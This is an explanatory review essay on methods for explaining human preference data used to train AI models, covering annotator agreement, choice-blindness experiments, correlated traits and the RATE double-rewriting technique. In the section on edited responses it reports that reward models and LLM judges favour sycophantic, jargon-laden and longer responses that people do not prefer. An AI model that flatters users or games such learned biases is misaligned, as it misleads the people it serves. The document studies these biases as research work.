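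Some of the disagreement is inconsistency. When one model applied the same principles to the same pairs again, its votes matched its earlier ones only 80.5% of the time. That is surprisingly low, since the researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer. Something else may have changed between runs, such as the order of the responses.

A model's agreement with itself is 0.61 and its agreement with another model is 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance. If the inconsistency is random and about equal for all the models, dividing the second figure by the first corrects for it and gives 0.73, or 86% agreement. Two perfectly consistent models would then still disagree about which response fits a principle in roughly one pair of responses in seven.

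Agreement varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other models only 66% of the time on the original principles. DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, almost as often as the average model agreed with itself. Using a more capable LLM annotator may therefore help more than rewriting the principles. But capable models may be more consistent with themselves than average, in which case more of their remaining disagreement would come from interpreting the principles differently.

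The models also disagreed about whether a principle applied at all. They agreed 82.8% of the time with the original principles and 80.9% with ICAI+, while one model repeating the original task agreed with itself 87.0% of the time. The new principles aren't necessarily harder to apply, because models agree less by chance when principles apply to about half of pairs than when they rarely apply. Two models that each marked a random 14% of pairs would agree on 76% of all pairs, mostly because both would usually answer "neither". If each marked a random 51%, they would agree on only half. Agreement of 80.9% on principles that apply often may therefore be the better result.

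### Different discoverers, different explanations

Changing the model that discovers the principles can produce a very different explanation with similar accuracy. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of test choices, respectively, when LLM executors applied them. DeepSeek's principles include expressing understanding of the user's concern and focusing on personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving detailed cleaning steps and offering advice about cash flow.

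Readers might conclude from the first constitution that PRISM participants want to be understood, and from the second that they want practical help. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close, so other pairs may have more in common. The discoverer may also be only part of the reason the two differ. GPT-4o alone produced quite different constitutions for Group B from one run to the next, so two runs of DeepSeek might also differ.

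*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) tries to get a wider range of explanations from each pair of texts. The paper argues that ICAI misses much of what goes into a complex choice because it explains each choice in a single pass. In the new method, personas debate the two texts and offer competing reasons for the choice, which the method then turns into principles.

On MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two sets of preferences about creative work, Democratic ICAI predicted choices better on average across tasks than other methods based on principles, and better than prompting a model to deliberate before choosing. Language models also chose its constitutions over others in comparisons.

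Kingslin and colleagues applied the principles with two executors, an LLM and a decision tree. But their main result is an average across tasks, which doesn't show that the gain holds for each executor. If only the LLM improved, the longer list of considerations might just give the model more ways to justify its own choice. If only the tree did worse, that might be because a small tree can't combine many weak considerations. Majority vote would be a useful third executor because it has neither problem.

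The models' preference for the new constitutions is weaker evidence than the gain in prediction, because a model may prefer a constitution that is detailed and well written, whether or not it fits people's choices.

### Checking a difference between groups

A researcher who reports that two groups prefer different things should check whether the difference remains when a different model applies the principles, and when a different rule does. Suppose an LLM applies a constitution written from older people's choices, and its answers match 68% of their choices and 60% of younger people's. If majority vote is used instead, the figures are 63% and 62%. The gap shrinks from eight points to one, although the principles and the people are the same.

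The LLM's own preferences might explain this gap. If they are closer to the older people's, it will match more of their choices whatever constitution it is given. Having the LLM choose for both groups without a constitution would test this. If its match rate is still eight points higher for older people, the original gap is not evidence about the principles.

In the PRISM study, Group A's principles were nearly all about concision, so a majority vote would probably give much the same result as GPT-4o did. The results for Group B's constitutions are less likely to stay the same. Their principles had little in common, so on many pairs there may be few votes to count, and GPT-4o may have chosen on some basis other than the principles.

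Comparing the groups on a single principle requires an LLM annotator but not an executor. If the annotator makes random mistakes equally often for both groups, a real difference between them will look smaller. At the level of inconsistency that Clifford and colleagues measured, a gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 8. Mistakes that are more common for one group can create a false gap, as in the earlier politeness example. When two LLM annotators give clearly different gaps, the researcher should have people judge the pairs the annotators disagree on.

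Repeating the analysis is cheap. Clifford and colleagues estimate that all the model calls behind their published results, which cover both methods in all 18 set-ups, cost about $250.

A difference can remain after all these changes and still be misleading. Models have many of the same preferences, so a second LLM annotator may repeat the first one's mistakes, and a majority vote will include them. Changing the model or executor also can't correct for a biased selection of pairs, such as the one in the PRISM study.

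## Whether the explanations name the reasons people had

A description can predict a group's choices, whichever model uses it to make the predictions, even if it isn't the reason people made those choices. Researchers can look for the reason by asking people why they chose what they did, or by changing one thing about a response and seeing whether people choose differently.

### Comparing features with written reasons

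Community Alignment includes reasons that annotators wrote for some of their choices. What's In My Human Feedback learns and names its features without these reasons, so Movva and colleagues could check the features against them. For each of 5,000 random pairs, they gave GPT-5 the written reason and the descriptions of the four features active in the pair, and asked whether the reason mentioned any of those features.

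One annotator chose a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and GPT-5 matched this reason to the feature for lists. Another chose a plot outline because it was the most structured. The strongest feature in that pair was about time management, so GPT-5 found no match.

At least one of the four features matched in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% when GPT-5 received four random inactive features instead.

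The comparison with inactive features is necessary because many reasons are broad. For example, "helpful and practical" fits a feature about practical suggestions almost regardless of how the two responses differed. If the four features match independently, each inactive feature has to fit only about 10% of reasons for at least one of the four to fit 33%. The same calculation gives 21% for each active feature, so annotators were about twice as likely to mention a feature when the responses differed on it.

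The features therefore describe things annotators notice, but a match doesn't prove that the feature was the reason for the choice. An annotator who chose by tossing a coin and then had to justify the choice would probably look for a difference between the responses, and the active features are a list of those differences. A useful control would be to have other people guess the annotators' reasons. If the guesses matched the features as often as the annotators' own explanations do, the 60% match rate would show only that the features and explanations describe the same texts.

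The prompt also told GPT-5 to ignore direction, so a person who loved a list and one who hated it would both match the feature for lists. One annotator, for example, praised a restaurant recommendation for its locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. If the sustainability feature was active in that pair, this praise would count as support for it, even though the feature lowers a response's chance of winning.

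The reasons that didn't match aren't strong evidence against the features either. Many are short, and because annotators chose among four responses, a reason may refer to a response outside the pair.

Three outside researchers found all 47 features they reviewed interpretable and 41 of them helpful. "Interpretable" meant they thought they could easily tell whether a response had the feature, and "helpful" meant they would explore it further if they were studying the dataset.

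Three reviewers can catch unclear or useless descriptions, and Movva and colleagues call the review a basic "sniff test". But the reviewers couldn't know the annotators' reasons, because they hadn't made the choices themselves.

### What people can report about their own choices

Comparing features with people's written reasons works only if people know why they chose. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an experiment in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that nobody mentioned position and people instead made up reasons based on differences they thought they saw.

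The rule "people choose the pair on the right" would have predicted these choices better than any of the reasons people gave. A feature that predicts choices may therefore be the correct explanation even if nobody mentions it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had turned down, often in detail and with confidence.

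Wu tried the same trick with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, shown side by side. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. For four of each person's 20 pairs, this was the response they had rejected.

People pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. Wu then sorted the reasons by which response they described.

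| What the person wrote | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One person chose a response without a list, was then shown the other response, and praised its "clear list of steps". This would probably have counted as a match in the comparison by Movva and colleagues, even though the person had chosen the response without the list, because the responses differ in whether they have a list and the reason mentions one.

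Some of the results favor self-reports. Among the reasons specific enough to trace, 62% described the response the person had actually chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. So people often remember what they liked, but they may not know what decided their choice. Someone who chose a response for its length, for instance, might remember a helpful example in it.

The 91% may also overstate how often annotators would miss a swap in practice. Professional platforms often keep both responses visible, which would make a swap easier to spot. Nine people who never reported a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed but not objected. Language models also did most of the sorting in the table, and a second round of checks moved 13 reasons out of the group describing the rejected response.

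The participants may not have cared much about these choices. They agreed with HH-RLHF's original labels only 56% of the time. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Reasons for a choice about religion may therefore be more reliable than reasons for a choice between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one of Wu's examples.

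### Do people explain their choices consistently?

Even if a single reason is unreliable, many reasons from the same person might reveal something stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets, each with four annotators who explained their labels. In one, the annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they judged how closely two sentences matched in meaning.

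The researchers turned each label and explanation into an embedding and removed some of the information that came from the sentences themselves. They then trained a program to identify which of the four annotators had written the explanation. On the first dataset, the program was right 57.3% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average embedding of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. The other dataset showed the same pattern.

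Annotators have individual habits, but these are hard to see in one explanation. Some are habits of writing. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most first-person pronouns and words like "might". The embedding also included the label, and some annotators used certain labels more than others, which would have helped the program.

People's explanations can be consistent without being accurate. Someone who praises clarity after every choice would be easy to recognise, but could still be choosing the longer response each time. Chen and colleagues also studied judgements about sentences rather than preferences between responses, with only four people per dataset.

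These habits can distort comparisons between groups. If two prolific annotators in the older group always mention lists, older people's reasons will seem to be about lists. A researcher should average each person's reasons before comparing the groups.

### Traits that come together

Choices alone don't reliably show why people made them, because longer responses also tend to be more detailed and have more formatting. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the more detailed response is also the longer one in 95% of 1,000 pairs, and that people choose the more detailed response 60% of the time, regardless of length. They would then choose the more detailed response in 600 pairs and the longer one in 590, so length would look almost as important as detail.

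A regression that includes both traits has to separate them using the 50 pairs where they conflict. People choose the more detailed response in about 30 of those pairs, but that could easily happen by chance. With many more pairs, the regression could separate the traits if it had perfect measurements of both.

But measurements of detail won't be perfect. A program can count words exactly, while an LLM annotator has to judge which response is more detailed. Suppose it names the wrong one in 10% of pairs, at random:

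| LLM annotator's judgement | Pairs | People chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| The longer response is more detailed | 860 | 515 (60%) |
| The shorter response is more detailed | 140 | 75 (54%) |

In 95 of the 140 pairs where length and detail appear to conflict, the LLM annotator made a mistake and the longer response was the more detailed one. These mistakes make people seem to choose length over detail. A logistic regression on these figures gives length about twice the weight of detail, even though length had no effect on anyone's choice. Collecting more pairs would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

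The same problem may affect the length control that Movva and colleagues use. When a program measures length exactly but another trait badly, a regression can attribute some of that trait's effect to length, so some of their win-rate changes may be too small. The form of the control can also cause errors. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* notes that people may like longer responses only up to a point. A regression that treats every extra word alike would miss this and could attribute the rest of length's effect to another trait.

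### Rewriting a response twice

An experiment avoids these problems by changing one trait directly. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models. A language model rewrites a response to add or remove a trait and leave everything else alone, and the reward model scores both versions.

The difficulty is that language models tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a review's score, but typos should lower it. When GPT-4o rewrote each review to change whether it began with a vowel, it fixed the typos without being asked.

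RATE has the model rewrite the rewrite, to put the original trait back. One review went through these versions:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The two rewrites differ in the first letter but neither has typos, so comparing them gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate, while RATE's stayed near zero.

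The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same whether the model is adding the trait or removing it, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the trait is present. One such side effect, fixing typos, probably meets both assumptions.

Rewriting twice doesn't cancel every side effect. If removing faith from the condolence that Ana preferred also removes some warmth, putting faith back may restore the warmth. The two rewrites then differ in both faith and warmth.

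Adding a trait can also have a different effect from removing it. Turning a good paragraph into a list may do more harm than turning a good list into a paragraph. RATE can estimate these effects separately, and a researcher has to decide which one matters.

On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' reported bias towards length may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The result shows that correlated traits can greatly exaggerate an effect in practice. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to length, because RATE measures what makes a model's score change.

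### Testing edited responses on people

The closest test on people comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses meant to differ in one trait: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which response won. Reward models and language models acting as judges compared the same responses.

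The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

People chose the sycophantic response about half the time, while the language model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. This suggests that open flattery doesn't make people prefer a response on average, though it could have pleased some people and annoyed others.

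The result for structure supports the pipelines. The models preferred the structured response 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with people on about 15% of pairs. If both figures describe the same models, people must have preferred the structured response in at least 74% of pairs. In a sample of 2,500 ordinary preference pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured.

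ICAI, What's In My Human Feedback and Feedback Forensics all found that people on Chatbot Arena prefer answers with lists or formatting. The experiment suggests that formatting itself causes part of this preference, rather than just appearing more often in better answers.

When only one response in an ordinary pair used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In ordinary responses, jargon may often come with expertise, which would explain why people choose those responses without wanting the jargon itself.

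Some edits changed more than the intended trait. In the paper's example for length, the short response says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling and a 30-minute target, and replaces stress with "cortisol levels". The versions therefore differ in detail and jargon as well as length, and a second rewrite that shortens the long response would also remove the added detail and jargon. The edits also exaggerate each trait, so people who reject the edited responses might still like a milder version. With 100 pairs per trait, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

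### The missing test by group

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five traits in advance. No one appears to have published an experiment that edits responses to match descriptions from one of these pipelines and then tests the edits on the groups that are supposed to differ.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple for lists, since the effect of prose varied with age in Community Alignment. A researcher could rewrite the same answers as lists and as prose, and have younger and older people choose between them. Everyone would judge the same pairs, so differences in what the groups ask about couldn't affect the result. If older people chose lists more often, that would be good evidence that format affects the groups differently. It wouldn't show why, since older people might find lists easier to read or just more familiar.

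Smaller differences take more choices to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, each group would have to make about 390 choices, ideally one per person. For a gap of two points, each group would have to make about 9,800.

Small effects are hard to detect even when a study doesn't compare groups. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people who judge responses slightly prefer certain words, which could explain why chatbots overuse them. Testing such small preferences directly would take a very large number of ratings. The researchers instead scored different versions of 50 abstracts by how many of the suspected words they contained, and compared the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring versions of each abstract. This makes the difference between versions larger but harder to attribute to particular words,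 because a version can score highly for containing a word like "radar" that probably nobody prefers.

The same compromise would help in testing a pipeline's output. A researcher could edit responses to follow all the principles in a constitution at once, then test whether the intended group prefers the edited versions. If the group does, the researcher could test each principle separately, but there would otherwise be little reason to.

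### Does the cause matter if a model learns the feature anyway?

Movva et al. and Findeis et al. reply that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused people's choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* makes the same point about language models used as judges.

The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports this reply. On the edited pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the model had come to favour traits that people, if anything, slightly disliked. A developer who saw in advance that jargon predicted people's choices could have expected this.

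But a model's tendencies don't always come from people's choices. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping half the labels at random, which left no information about what people preferred. A model trained this way still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A developer can therefore use a list of features that predict choices to anticipate what a model might learn, but the list can't account for everything the model learns.

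The reason for people's choices still matters when comparing groups. If older people choose responses with jargon because those responses are more accurate, it is false that older people like jargon, even if a model trained on their choices learns to use jargon.

Causes also matter to developers deciding what to correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated trait was always marked as the worse one. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The correction makes sense for jargon because people didn't share the models' preference for it. But people did prefer responses with lists, so a developer who treated that preference as an accident of the data could train the model to avoid something people want.
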